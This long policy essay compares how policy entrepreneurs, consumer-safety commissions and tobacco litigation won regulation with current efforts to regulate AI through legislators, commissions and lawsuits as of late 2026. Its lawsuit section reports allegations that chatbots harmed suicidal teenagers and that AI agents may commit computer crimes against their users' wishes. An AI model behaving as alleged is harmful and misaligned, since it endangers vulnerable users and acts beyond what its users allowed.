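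The president's electoral incentives are also different. Nixon wanted a second term and knew whom he would probably have to beat, whereas President Donald Trump cannot run again and neither party has chosen its candidate for 2028. A senator or governor seeking a nomination has more reason than Trump to look for an issue on which 64% of the public agrees, and rivals for that nomination would then have to decide whether to make a similar proposal.

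## Policy entrepreneurs: the 1972 Consumer Product Safety Act

The Consumer Product Safety Act owed much to a few senators and their aides, who worked on it for five years. They had no scandal like the one over General Motors' detectives to help them, and no presidential rivals were competing to be tough on dangerous household products.

### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly act on matters they have neglected for years. He interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy, and concluded that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Officials come to see a condition such as children's burns as a problem that government should solve. Specialists work on proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. Elections and shifts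 in the public mood change what politicians will support.

Major change becomes likely when all three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, because attention moves on or sympathetic officials leave. There is rarely time to design a solution after a window opens, so a policy entrepreneur needs to have one ready and convince officials that it fits the problem worrying them. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers, who can't make a wave but can be ready to paddle when it comes. He judged entrepreneurs at least somewhat important in 15 of his 23 case studies.

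Policy entrepreneurs inside and outside government can do different things. Ralph Nader could publish research, brief reporters and take an idea from one office to the next until somebody adopted it. But only a committee chairman could schedule a hearing or bring a bill to a committee vote, and his aides usually chose the witnesses and drafted the bill.

### Magnuson and his staff

Warren Magnuson, a Democrat from Washington state, became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in 1955 and for years had a reputation as a friend of business. According to McMannon's *Warren G. Magnuson and consumer protection*, the usual explanations for his later interest in consumers are his narrow re-election in 1962 and the influence of his staff.

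Michael Pertschuk, a young lawyer, joined the committee in 1964 to work for its new consumer subcommittee and became chief counsel in 1968. He later wrote a memoir arguing that aides did most of the work behind Magnuson's achievements, according to a review in Washington Monthly (2017).

In one example from *On the Side of the Angels* (Pertschuk, 1981), a Seattle paediatrician, Abraham Bergman, told Senator Magnuson early in 1967 about the burned children who kept coming to the local children's hospital. Magnuson asked his staff to deal with it, and in February he introduced a bill letting the government set stricter standards for flammable fabrics. Textile lobbyists warned that "blood would run in the halls of Congress". The committee approved the bill unanimously after two days of hearings, and President Johnson signed it in December. Pertschuk said that a handful of senators and their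 staff had won such laws without lobbies, grassroots organisation or campaign contributions.

The 1967 law strengthened one that Congress had passed in 1953, after newspapers reported horrific burns from "torch sweaters". The cotton industry had drafted the 1953 law with sympathetic members of Congress. That law adopted the industry's own weak standard and gave regulators no power to raise it. The public was angrier in 1953 than in 1967, yet the 1953 law was much weaker, which supports Pertschuk's view that staff mattered. But the political climate had also changed by 1967, and Pertschuk was describing his own success.

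Magnuson's aides had a lot of freedom. *Interviews of Senator Warren Magnuson's Commerce Committee Staff*, which Pertschuk recorded for his memoir, includes a story from Manny Rouvelas, who handled shipping. The night before the committee was due to vote on a tanker safety bill, the Republicans' counsel received a letter warning that President Nixon's advisers would recommend a veto. He told Rouvelas, but the senators didn't find out until they had approved the bill. Nixon later took credit for the law. The story is good evidence that aides had influence and a reason to worry about how they used it.

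The aides also worked closely with outside advocates. Ed Cohen, who helped write the 1972 Act, told Pertschuk that when he needed technical advice on car safety, he called public-interest lobbyists instead of General Motors or Ford. These advocates could never have matched the companies' lobbying budgets, but they did not need to, because the person drafting the bill was already asking for their help.

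### What a temporary commission could do

In the 1960s Congress regulated household products one at a time, often after a tragedy. Magnuson and Norris Cotton, the committee's senior Republican, proposed a temporary commission to study them all together. In November 1967, Public Law 90-146 created the National Commission on Product Safety. The commission had seven members, no more than four from one party. It could spend up to $2 million, and the law gave it powers that no advocacy group had.

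- It could subpoena witnesses and documents, and make companies answer written questions under oath. A court could punish anyone who refused.
- It could publish what it learned, except for trade secrets and other confidential business details, after giving manufacturers up to 30 days to comment.
- It could ask federal agencies for information and pay for its own research.

The commissioners included Pertschuk and a recently retired head of product testing at Sears. Pertschuk remained the committee's chief counsel, so he was helping to write advice for the committee he worked for.

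The commission held 22 days of hearings, according to *Governing Safety*, a history of its work. Many examined whether manufacturers and private testing bodies, such as Underwriters Laboratories, could protect the public without federal rules. The commission concluded that they could not. Voluntary standards required broad agreement within an industry, so the least responsible companies could hold the others back, and nobody could enforce the standards.

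Arnold Elkind, the commission's chairman, presented its final report to the Senate Commerce Committee in *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970). The report named 16 categories of products that included unreasonably dangerous models. Glass in sliding doors and similar fittings injured about 150,000 people a year, though safety glass would have prevented most of the injuries. Rotary lawnmowers injured another 140,000. Some furniture polish was mostly petroleum but was coloured like a soft drink, pleasantly scented and sold in ordinary screw-cap bottles. Children had died after drinking it.

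The commission's best-known figures were much larger. It estimated that accidents involving household products injured 20 million Americans a year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. These totals included accidents that no product standard could have prevented. When Magnuson asked how many a new law would stop, Elkind said between 10% and 20%, and settled on 15%. That would still be 4,500 deaths a year, but far fewer than the number senators quoted.

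Even the totals were uncertain, and the report admitted that data on injuries were "far from satisfactory". The commission had tried to improve the data by having hospitals near Washington and Memphis send in reports by touch-tone telephone. But the estimates came from a bipartisan commission that Congress had created, and they went almost unchallenged at the hearing. Advocates could have made the same estimates, but manufacturers would have found them easier to dismiss.

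The commission also gave Congress a complete draft law, and Magnuson planned to introduce it within hours of the hearing. Senator Howard Baker had not seen the text, but he had read in that morning's Washington Post that Magnuson had already introduced it. He said he assumed Pertschuk had helped write it. In Kingdon's terms, the staff had prepared the problem and the proposal together, and the newspapers were already reporting both.

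Some companies improved their products before there was any law. The commission reported that manufacturers had often cooperated fully in response to "our mildest inquiries". It probably helped that the manufacturers knew the commission could issue subpoenas.

### The fight over an independent agency

Elkind wanted a new agency that dealt only with product safety. He argued that the subject attracted so little interest that a large department would neglect it, and the report cited earlier safety programmes that had lacked money and staff for this reason. Cotton worried that a new agency would overlap with existing ones and never have enough staff to do its job. Magnuson pointed out that independent agencies sometimes became captives of the industries they regulated. In response, Elkind proposed a Consumer Safety Advocate, an official who would argue the public's case inside the agency.

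Industry was less hostile to an independent safety agency than one might expect. In 1969 Underwriters Laboratories informally polled more than 50 industry officials on who should perform 14 possible government safety functions. They preferred an independent agency for 12, though nobody yet knew what the agency would be like.

The Nixon administration instead wanted to give the new powers to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which already contained the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also proposed raising the FDA's budget by 70%. Democrats saw this as an attempt to head off reform. The Senate's bill would have created an independent agency and moved the FDA's work into it, which alarmed the drug companies.

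Lynn Sutcliffe, another committee aide, told Pertschuk that the FDA clause was a "lightning rod" because opponents concentrated on it and supporters could then give it up. Sutcliffe's memory of the bill was hazy, and he said part of the story came from reading drafts of Pertschuk's book, so the clause may have been a less clever tactic than it later seemed.

The House removed the FDA from the plan but kept the independent agency, and passed its version 319 to 50, according to Voteview. The final Act left out the Consumer Safety Advocate. It created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a permanent agency that later proved much weaker than its supporters had hoped.

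### Whether individuals or timing mattered more

*Regulation by the numbers* (Kelman, 1974) places the Act at the end of a "consumerist boom". Congress had already passed separate laws on flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors, household poisons and toys, most of them in the late 1960s. If Congress was so willing to pass safety laws, Magnuson and Pertschuk may just have happened to be in the right positions at the time.

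Many senators besides Magnuson wanted to be consumer champions, but few chaired a committee that could get the bills passed. Pertschuk and Joan Claybrook, a former congressional aide and ally of Nader, recalled that Magnuson's committee had taken over bills from Senators Gaylord Nelson, Philip Hart and Abraham Ribicoff, and that Ribicoff was furious. Hart minded less, because he thought his packaging bill could not pass otherwise.

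Good timing was not enough either. Ribicoff had sponsored a separate bill to create an agency that would represent consumers before other federal agencies, but opponents blocked it in the Senate in October 1972, the same month as the Act. Nader (1972), in *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills*, blamed lobbying by the White House and large companies. Like the product safety bill, this one had skilled supporters and the public mood behind it. But no commission had spent two years collecting evidence for it, and its benefits were harder to picture than sparing a child from a burn.

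Congress would probably have kept passing product safety laws in the early 1970s whoever chaired the Commerce Committee. Without the commission, though, Congress might well have kept regulating one product at a time, and Nixon would have had a better chance of keeping the new powers inside his own administration. Magnuson and his staff probably had more effect on the law's breadth and the agency's independence than on whether Congress acted.

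### Lobbying without a friendly committee

Pertschuk left the Senate in 1977 and later helped found an institute that trained public-interest lobbyists. His book *Giant Killers* (1986) describes five campaigns that such lobbyists won, including one in which health groups persuaded Congress to require stronger, rotating warnings on cigarette packets. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the book (1986), he thought effective lobbying depended on broad grassroots support, committed leaders and sympathetic media.

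This is quite different from his account of 1967, in which a few senators and aides managed without any grassroots organisation. The most likely reason is that public-interest lobbyists had fewer friends in power under President Reagan. Without an ally like Magnuson as chairman, they could no longer rely on the committee's staff and had to show politicians that voters cared.

Kirkus Reviews (1986) complained that Pertschuk told the stories mostly from the winners' side and assumed that the causes he liked were in the public interest. The book also covers only victories, so readers can't tell whether losing campaigns used the same tactics. At least two of its five campaigns were defensive. One stopped doctors from winning an exemption from federal trade regulation, and another blocked dam builders. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defensive campaigns usually have better odds.

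### AI's policy entrepreneurs

Among the politicians who have done most to promote rules on catastrophic AI risk, state legislators have passed laws, while members of Congress have mostly held hearings and introduced bills.

| Legislators | Main bills | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener, California state senator | SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025) | The governor vetoed the first and signed the second |
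| Alex Bores, New York assemblymember | RAISE Act (2025) | The governor signed it after negotiating changes |
| Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Not law |
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Not law |

Wiener fits Kingdon's description most closely. He had a proposal ready before most politicians were interested, lost, and came back with a narrower one when the politics had improved. He also chaired the state senate's budget committee when SB 53 passed, which gave him power in the legislature. Bores, a former software engineer, had technical knowledge that few legislators share, but he lost the June primary, so he could not take it to Congress.

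Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, are a bipartisan pair like Cotton and Magnuson. They led the subcommittee where Sam Altman testified in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Their 2025 bill would require developers to submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. But neither has chaired the Commerce Committee, which still has the main responsibility for technology in the Senate.

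The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further. Besides its ban and its pause, it would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has little chance of passing as written, but it may still help campaigners. Kingdon thought entrepreneurs often spend years "softening up" officials by getting them used to an idea. A complete ban could make the narrower ban that Casar also wants look moderate.

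Outside advocates work with these politicians much as Nader's allies worked with Magnuson's aides. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, officially sponsored both of Wiener's bills, meaning that it helped develop and promote them. Fortune described it in 2025 as a three-person nonprofit. In the 1960s a public commission could demand documents from companies. By contrast, in 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, subpoenaed Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin for his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, and Calvin denied that Musk was funding Encode.

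Democrats' victory in November could give some of these politicians more power. Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which can issue subpoenas, and he may become its chairman in January. Sanders is in line to lead the committee on health, education and labour, but that committee is better placed to investigate AI's effect on jobs than the safety of models.

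They would still have less help than Magnuson had. New America's *Congress Wasn't Always This Awful* notes that Congress has fewer staff than it used to, and argues that a senator facing a close race today would have to spend more time with wealthy donors, who would discourage him from annoying business. Rouvelas, who became a lobbyist, told Pertschuk that senators rarely phoned him for money during his first 20 years in the job, but were calling about six times a week by the time of the interview.

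### Whether AI has anything like the 1967 commission

Congress has created one large AI commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired from 2019 to 2021. Like the product safety commission, it gave Congress draft legislation, but it was mainly concerned with defence and competition with China. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and several colleagues proposed a bipartisan commission on how to regulate AI, but their bill did not pass.

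California has a closer equivalent. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice on frontier AI. They reported in June 2025 and recommended more openness from developers and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their advice, and Newsom signed it that September. The group gave a cautious governor a respectable reason to support a law, much as the 1967 commission did for senators. But it could not subpoena anyone, so it had to rely on what companies published or chose to share.

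A federal commission could subpoena AI developers for undisclosed test results and incident records. It need not be expensive. The 1967 commission's $2 million budget limit would be roughly $20 million today, less than the two AI super PAC networks spent on the Manhattan primary.

Time would be a bigger difficulty. Five years passed between the creation of the product safety commission and the 1972 Act, and AI developers release several new models a year. Companies might welcome a commission as a reason to put off legislation. Interim reports, which the 1967 law allowed, could reduce the delay. The product safety commission's early recommendations on toys helped Congress pass a toy safety law in 1969, before the commission had finished its work.

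## Lawsuits and legal petitions: tobacco

Campaigners without a committee chairman like Magnuson on their side can still go to a court or a regulatory agency, and opponents of smoking did both. In 1967 one lawyer's complaint to a regulator won them free airtime worth tens of millions of dollars a year. But smokers sued the cigarette companies for 40 years and won almost nothing before state governments also sued and forced a settlement in 1998.

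### How going to court narrows a money gap

A company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default, so even a poor plaintiff can force a rich company to respond, whereas a member of Congress can ignore a letter. The company can still pay for better lawyers and more expert witnesses, but it can't lobby jurors the way it can lobby legislators.

A lawsuit also lets an ordinary person force the other side to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a power that otherwise belongs mostly to governments. Both sides have this power during the stage called discovery. The plaintiff often needs no money to reach this stage, because many American lawyers work for a contingency fee, typically a third of any award and nothing if the client loses. This partly solves the free rider problem, since a lawyer who stands to earn a third of a large award has good reason to act even if no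 one else contributes.

The prospect of paying damages can also change what a company does. In an invented example, a company could make a product safer for $50 million, and preparing a case against it costs a lawyer $100,000.

| | Before internal documents come out | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **People who sue** | 20 | 400 |
| **Chance that each wins** | 5% | 40% |
| **Average award** | $1m | $2m |
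| **Company's expected damages** | $1m | $320m |
| **Lawyer's expected fee per case** | About $17,000 | About $267,000 |

At first a lawyer can expect to lose about $83,000 on each case, so few injured people can find a lawyer, and the company saves $49 million by not fixing the product. Then documents show that the company knew about the danger. Although the product is no more dangerous than before, juries become more willing to blame the company and to punish it with larger awards. Lawyers start to make money on the cases, and fixing the product becomes $270 million cheaper than facing the lawsuits.

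A company that expected its documents to become public would pay to fix a safety problem at the start. But it might also write less down or, as cigarette companies did, have its lawyers supervise sensitive research so that it could claim the results were confidential legal advice.

### Banzhaf's letter

In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a New York lawyer in his twenties, asked the television station WCBS for free time to answer its cigarette commercials, which he said presented smoking as manly and "a necessary part of a rich full life". He relied on the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to present both sides of an issue and which San Francisco's anti-smoking groups would also use in 1983. The station replied that it had already covered the health risks in its news programmes and had broadcast five free announcements by the American Cancer Society.

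Banzhaf sent the correspondence to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed broadcasters. On 2 June 1967 the FCC ruled that any station carrying cigarette advertisements must give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking, though not the roughly equal time Banzhaf wanted.

The three national networks, the Tobacco Institute, the advertisers' association and lawyers for dozens of stations asked the FCC to reconsider its ruling. They argued, among other things, that it would cost stations advertising revenue and reduce cigarette sales. In September the FCC rejected all their arguments in *Applicability of the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967).

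In *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the commission's ruling. The industry had argued that Congress settled the matter in 1965, when it required warnings on packets and forbade regulators to require them in advertisements. The court replied that the 1965 law dealt only with labels and advertising, and it refused to assume, without clear evidence, that Congress had wanted to limit what the public could learn about smoking.

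Time's *Cigarettes and Society* valued the free airtime at $75 million and quoted Banzhaf as saying, "All it took was a letter." He had left his law firm, which represented Philip Morris, and founded Action on Smoking and Health to check that stations obeyed the ruling. He expected the industry's appeal to the Supreme Court to cost his side about $25,000, or one three-thousandth of the airtime's value. His costs were low partly because government lawyers were also defending the ruling.

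Banzhaf also had unusually favourable law and evidence. Broadcasters needed a federal licence and had to serve the public interest to keep it. The Surgeon General and Congress had already said that smoking could be dangerous. The FCC stressed that its ruling applied only to cigarettes.

The messages, which were broadcast from July 1967 until the end of 1970, seem to have worked. *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) found that they had substantially reduced the share of teenagers who smoked.

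### Whether the advertising ban helped the industry

In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, starting on 2 January 1971. The political scientist Gideon Doron argued that the industry had wanted the ban, even though it looked like another victory for health campaigners. Once stations carried no cigarette advertisements, the fairness doctrine no longer required them to broadcast anti-smoking messages.

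Doron, in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, points out that cigarette companies advertised mainly to take customers from each other. A company that stopped alone would lose sales to its rivals, but they could all save money by stopping together. In July 1969, Joseph Cullman, speaking for the industry, told the Senate that the companies would stop advertising on air by September 1970 if Congress protected them from antitrust law. In 1968, an investment firm had estimated that a ban would raise the companies' earnings per share by 25% to more than 60%. The industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970.

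Doron's figures on smoking are less convincing, because they compare consumption per person before the ban with total sales after it. Consumption per person fell by an average of 1.6% a year from 1964 to 1970, and by 2.6% a year in the last three of those years, when anti-smoking messages were on the air. That implies a fall of only about 0.9% a year before the messages began. In the five years after the ban, total sales rose by 2.5% a year, but the population aged 14 and over was growing by nearly 2% a year in the early 1970s. Consumption per person therefore stopped falling but rose only slightly.

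The companies also had less choice than Doron suggests. Earlier in 1969, Time reported that Magnuson and his ally Senator Frank Moss planned to let the 1965 law's limits on regulators expire that summer, which would have freed the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission to write their own rules. An advertising ban that covered the whole industry was a fairly comfortable alternative. Lewit and colleagues concluded, by extrapolating from earlier data, that the ban discouraged teenage smoking about as much as the anti-smoking broadcasts had. If they were right, campaigners exchanged one useful policy for another about as good, and the companies saved money.

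### Forty years of failed suits

Smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against cigarette companies between 1954 and 1994. Only two won at trial, and both lost on appeal. The companies argued that nobody could prove what had caused a particular person's cancer, and that smokers had chosen to take a risk they knew about. The warning label that campaigners had wanted, which Congress required from 1966, strengthened the second argument.

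The tobacco companies refused to settle and fought every procedural point to make the plaintiffs' lawyers run out of money. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend everything it had. Contingency fees don't help much against this tactic, because no lawyer can afford to spend millions on a case with little chance of success.

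Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman with lung cancer, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages against a cigarette company in a lawsuit over a smoker's illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that federal labelling law blocked some of the family's claims but not the claim that the companies had deceived smokers. The family could have asked for a new trial, but dropped the case later that year because its lawyers no longer wanted to bear the cost.

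### Leaked documents and the state suits

In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers quoted internal papers from Brown and Williamson. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied thousands of pages. In a 1963 memo, the company's chief lawyer had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

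Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the industry that May. He asked the companies to repay what the state had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases, rather than suing on behalf of the smokers themselves. The companies' usual argument to a jury, that a smoker had chosen to smoke, didn't apply to Mississippi's taxpayers. Private lawyers paid for much of the work in return for a share of the proceeds. Arbitrators later awarded the lawyers for Mississippi, Florida and Texas about $8 billion.

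Other states copied Moore, and 41 of them had sued by the start of 1998, according to Glantz and Balbach. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown and Williamson's former head of research, testified in the Mississippi case in 1995 and said on television the next year that he believed the company's chief executive had lied to Congress. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, used discovery to make the tobacco companies hand over millions of pages of documents, which showed they had known for decades that nicotine was addictive and smoking caused disease.

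Whistleblowers and the states' resources helped discovery overcome the industry's defences. States had far more resources and patience than individual smokers, and Williams and Wigand both broke confidentiality agreements before the largest releases of documents. But the state suits gave Wigand a place to testify and turned an embarrassing leak into evidence that could cost the companies billions.

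### The 1998 settlement

Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately in 1997 and 1998 for a total of nearly $40 billion. The industry also agreed to a national deal, but that needed a law, and Congress rejected it in 1998. On 23 November that year the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. Under the agreement, the companies had to

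- pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and continue paying afterwards, with the amounts depending partly on how many cigarettes they sold;
- stop aiming their marketing at people under 18, and give up cartoon characters, billboards, advertisements on public transport and branded clothing;
- close the Tobacco Institute, their main lobbying organisation, and a research council that had spent decades casting doubt on the dangers of smoking;
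- put documents from the lawsuits on public websites;
- pay for a national foundation to discourage young people from smoking.

In return, the states gave up their claims, though individual smokers could still sue. The companies agreed to the advertising restrictions in a contract, which avoided some of the constitutional objections they could have raised against a law.

The manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers paid for much of the settlement. The increase may have been good for public health. Lewit and colleagues had estimated that a 10% rise in price cut the share of teenagers who smoked by about 12%. Later studies have mostly found smaller reductions.

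The agreement also protected the companies that signed it. A new company with no payments to make could have undercut them, so states passed laws requiring manufacturers that hadn't signed to pay into escrow accounts to cover possible future claims. States also came to depend on cigarette sales. In 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a judgment, attorneys general from many states asked for a smaller bond because they feared the company would miss its payments to the states.

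States spent most of the money on purposes other than tobacco control. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that states put about 30% of the payments they received from 2000 to 2005 into health care, more than a fifth into filling budget gaps, and only 3.5% into reducing tobacco use.

The litigation helped bring about regulation. The federal government brought its own case in 1999, and in 2006 a judge relied heavily on the industry's documents when she ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009, 55 years after the first smoker's suit, it cited her findings in the text of the law.

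### Suing over car design and polluted air

Car makers lost an important legal protection more quickly. In 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when another car hit it head-on and the steering column struck his head. He sued GM for a design that made his injuries worse, not for causing the crash. GM replied that cars were not meant for collisions, so it had no duty to design one that was safe in a crash.

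A federal appeals court rejected this defence in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). The judges held that crashes were a foreseeable result of driving, and that manufacturers had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. Katz had proposed much the same rule in 1956, and doctors had described the second collision even earlier. The decision came after the 1966 safety law, so it can't explain why Congress acted. But it gave manufacturers a reason to go beyond the federal standards, since Congress had said that meeting those standards would not protect a company from being sued.

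The Clean Air Act of 1970 used lawsuits differently, through a citizen suit provision that let anyone sue a polluter for breaking an emission standard, or sue the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to do something the law required. Plaintiffs had to give 60 days' notice in most cases. They could win a court order but not damages for themselves. A judge could make the other side pay the plaintiffs' legal costs, so a small group with a strong case could afford to sue.

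In the 1970s the Natural Resources Defense Council used this provision to sue the EPA over lead in the air. The EPA accepted that lead was harmful but had not put it on the list of pollutants for which it had to set national limits. In 1976 an appeals court ruled that the EPA had to list lead, and the agency set a limit two years later. The plaintiffs didn't need to find a child with lead poisoning and prove who was to blame, because Congress had already said what the agency had to do.

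### AI lawsuits in late 2026

The best-known early case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. The defendants later settled, so no jury decided whether they were responsible.

In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company had also struggled to make money, so the lawsuits may not have caused its failure. People with claims against a bankrupt company often receive only part of what it owes them.

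Most of the newer cases are against OpenAI. At the end of 2025 there were at least 10 known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI, according to Psychiatric Times (2026), and by October 2026 OpenAI alone faced dozens of private suits. A California court has grouped many of them. In the eight cases behind the request to group them, families blame ChatGPT for the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a nonprofit that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. In November, parents in North Carolina sued Google because their 13-year-old daughter had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its chatbot, according to *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health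 Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026).

OpenAI's defences resemble those of the cigarette companies. It says that Adam Raine, the 16-year-old in the best-known case, had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's defences could still be right. Epidemiologists had strong evidence on smoking and lung cancer by the 1950s, but nobody has comparable evidence on how often chatbots cause or prevent suicides.

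State governments have joined the lawsuits over AI much sooner than they joined those over tobacco. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states did so on 14 October, and Oregon followed on 17 November. Seven of the eight October states have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), although Republicans in Congress have been slow to propose strict AI laws. The October states used the same lawyers and much of the same text in their complaints.

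The eight states' suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when it knew they were not (Tim Bernard and Justin Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). This approach has already worked against Meta, which agreed in August to pay $942 million over harm to young users of its social media. That was about two days' revenue for Meta, so it may not change the company's calculations much. Oregon is seeking more than twice as much from OpenAI, at least $2.035 billion.

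No jury appears to have decided yet whether a developer is liable for a death linked to its chatbot. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* still treated the question as open. In the most prominent verdict of 2026, Elon Musk lost his suit over OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business because he had waited too long to sue, according to California Insider's *OpenAI Verdict a Diversion From Coming Wave of AI Litigation, Lawyer Says*.

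Discovery has also revealed little so far about how developers make safety decisions. The judge in the grouped California cases approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The National Law Review expects those lawyers to ask for internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Musk's suit has revealed more. In a 2025 deposition, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed writing a long memo that accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. His testimony was damaging to Altman, but it was not evidence that OpenAI had hidden a dangerous test result.

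### Why catastrophic risk is harder to take to court

A judge can act quickly when a particular person is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Someone who fears that a future model will help terrorists make a biological weapon has no such case, because everyone shares that danger, it may never happen, and federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete or imminent injury.

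Waiting for the harm would not solve the problem, because damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage this year. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the catastrophe killed most people, there might be no courts left to award damages.

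Consumer protection law partly avoids the need for victims. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, is suing OpenAI over its safety claims, and said that no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Some states already apply the same reasoning to what developers say about catastrophic risk, and others could. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The suits also raise the danger of AI agents committing computer crimes against their users' wishes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

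One drawback of these suits is that a company can avoid them by promising less. Attorneys general have much less to enforce against a developer that publishes nothing than against one that publishes a detailed safety plan. Laws that require developers to publish their plans would remove the advantage of publishing nothing.

A petition like Banzhaf's would be harder to bring today because AI developers don't need a federal licence, and no agency has a duty to make sure they serve the public interest. Citizen suits would also need a law that set clear duties for developers or a regulator, so campaigners would have to win in a legislature first.

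The chatbot cases may still help with larger dangers, because the same internal records could show how a company treats warnings from its safety staff and whether it delays a release after a bad test. But companies often persuade judges to keep such records secret, and many cases end in private settlements. Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco companies required that their records be made public, and the states suing OpenAI could demand the same.

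## State and local laws, and the fight over preemption

Campaigners who cannot win in Congress can try a state legislature or a city council, where an industry may have fewer allies. Once several states or cities have passed different rules, the industry often drops its blanket opposition to regulation and asks for a single law that covers everyone. Such a law relies on preemption, the rule that a higher level of government can override lower levels' laws on the same subject. The single law can extend the strictest state's rules to the whole country or replace them with weaker ones.

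### How state laws change the bargaining

Suppose three states have passed different safety rules for the same product. The figures here are invented.

| | Cost to the industry | Benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|
| **No law anywhere** | $0 | $0 |
| **Different laws in three states** | $900m | $800m |
| **Weak national law** | $100m | $300m |
| **Strong national law** | $700m | $2bn |

Before any state acts, the industry pays nothing, so it fights both strong and weak national laws. Once states have acted, a strong national law would save the industry $200 million and a weak one would save it $800 million. The public would gain another $1.2 billion from the strong law but lose $500 million from the weak one, even though the weak law would have looked like progress a few years earlier.

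State laws help campaigners partly because blocking a federal bill takes fewer votes than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop a weak federal law that would override state rules. Campaigners with no state laws to defend need far more allies, because they have to get a law passed. State laws also force a rich industry to seek change, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that rich interests are better at defending existing policy than at changing it.

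### California's exemption for car emissions

Los Angeles had notorious smog, and California was the first state to regulate car emissions. A 1960 state law required exhaust controls on new cars once a state board had approved two suitable devices. The carmakers said they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the board approved four devices, all made by independent firms, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the deadline with their own equipment.

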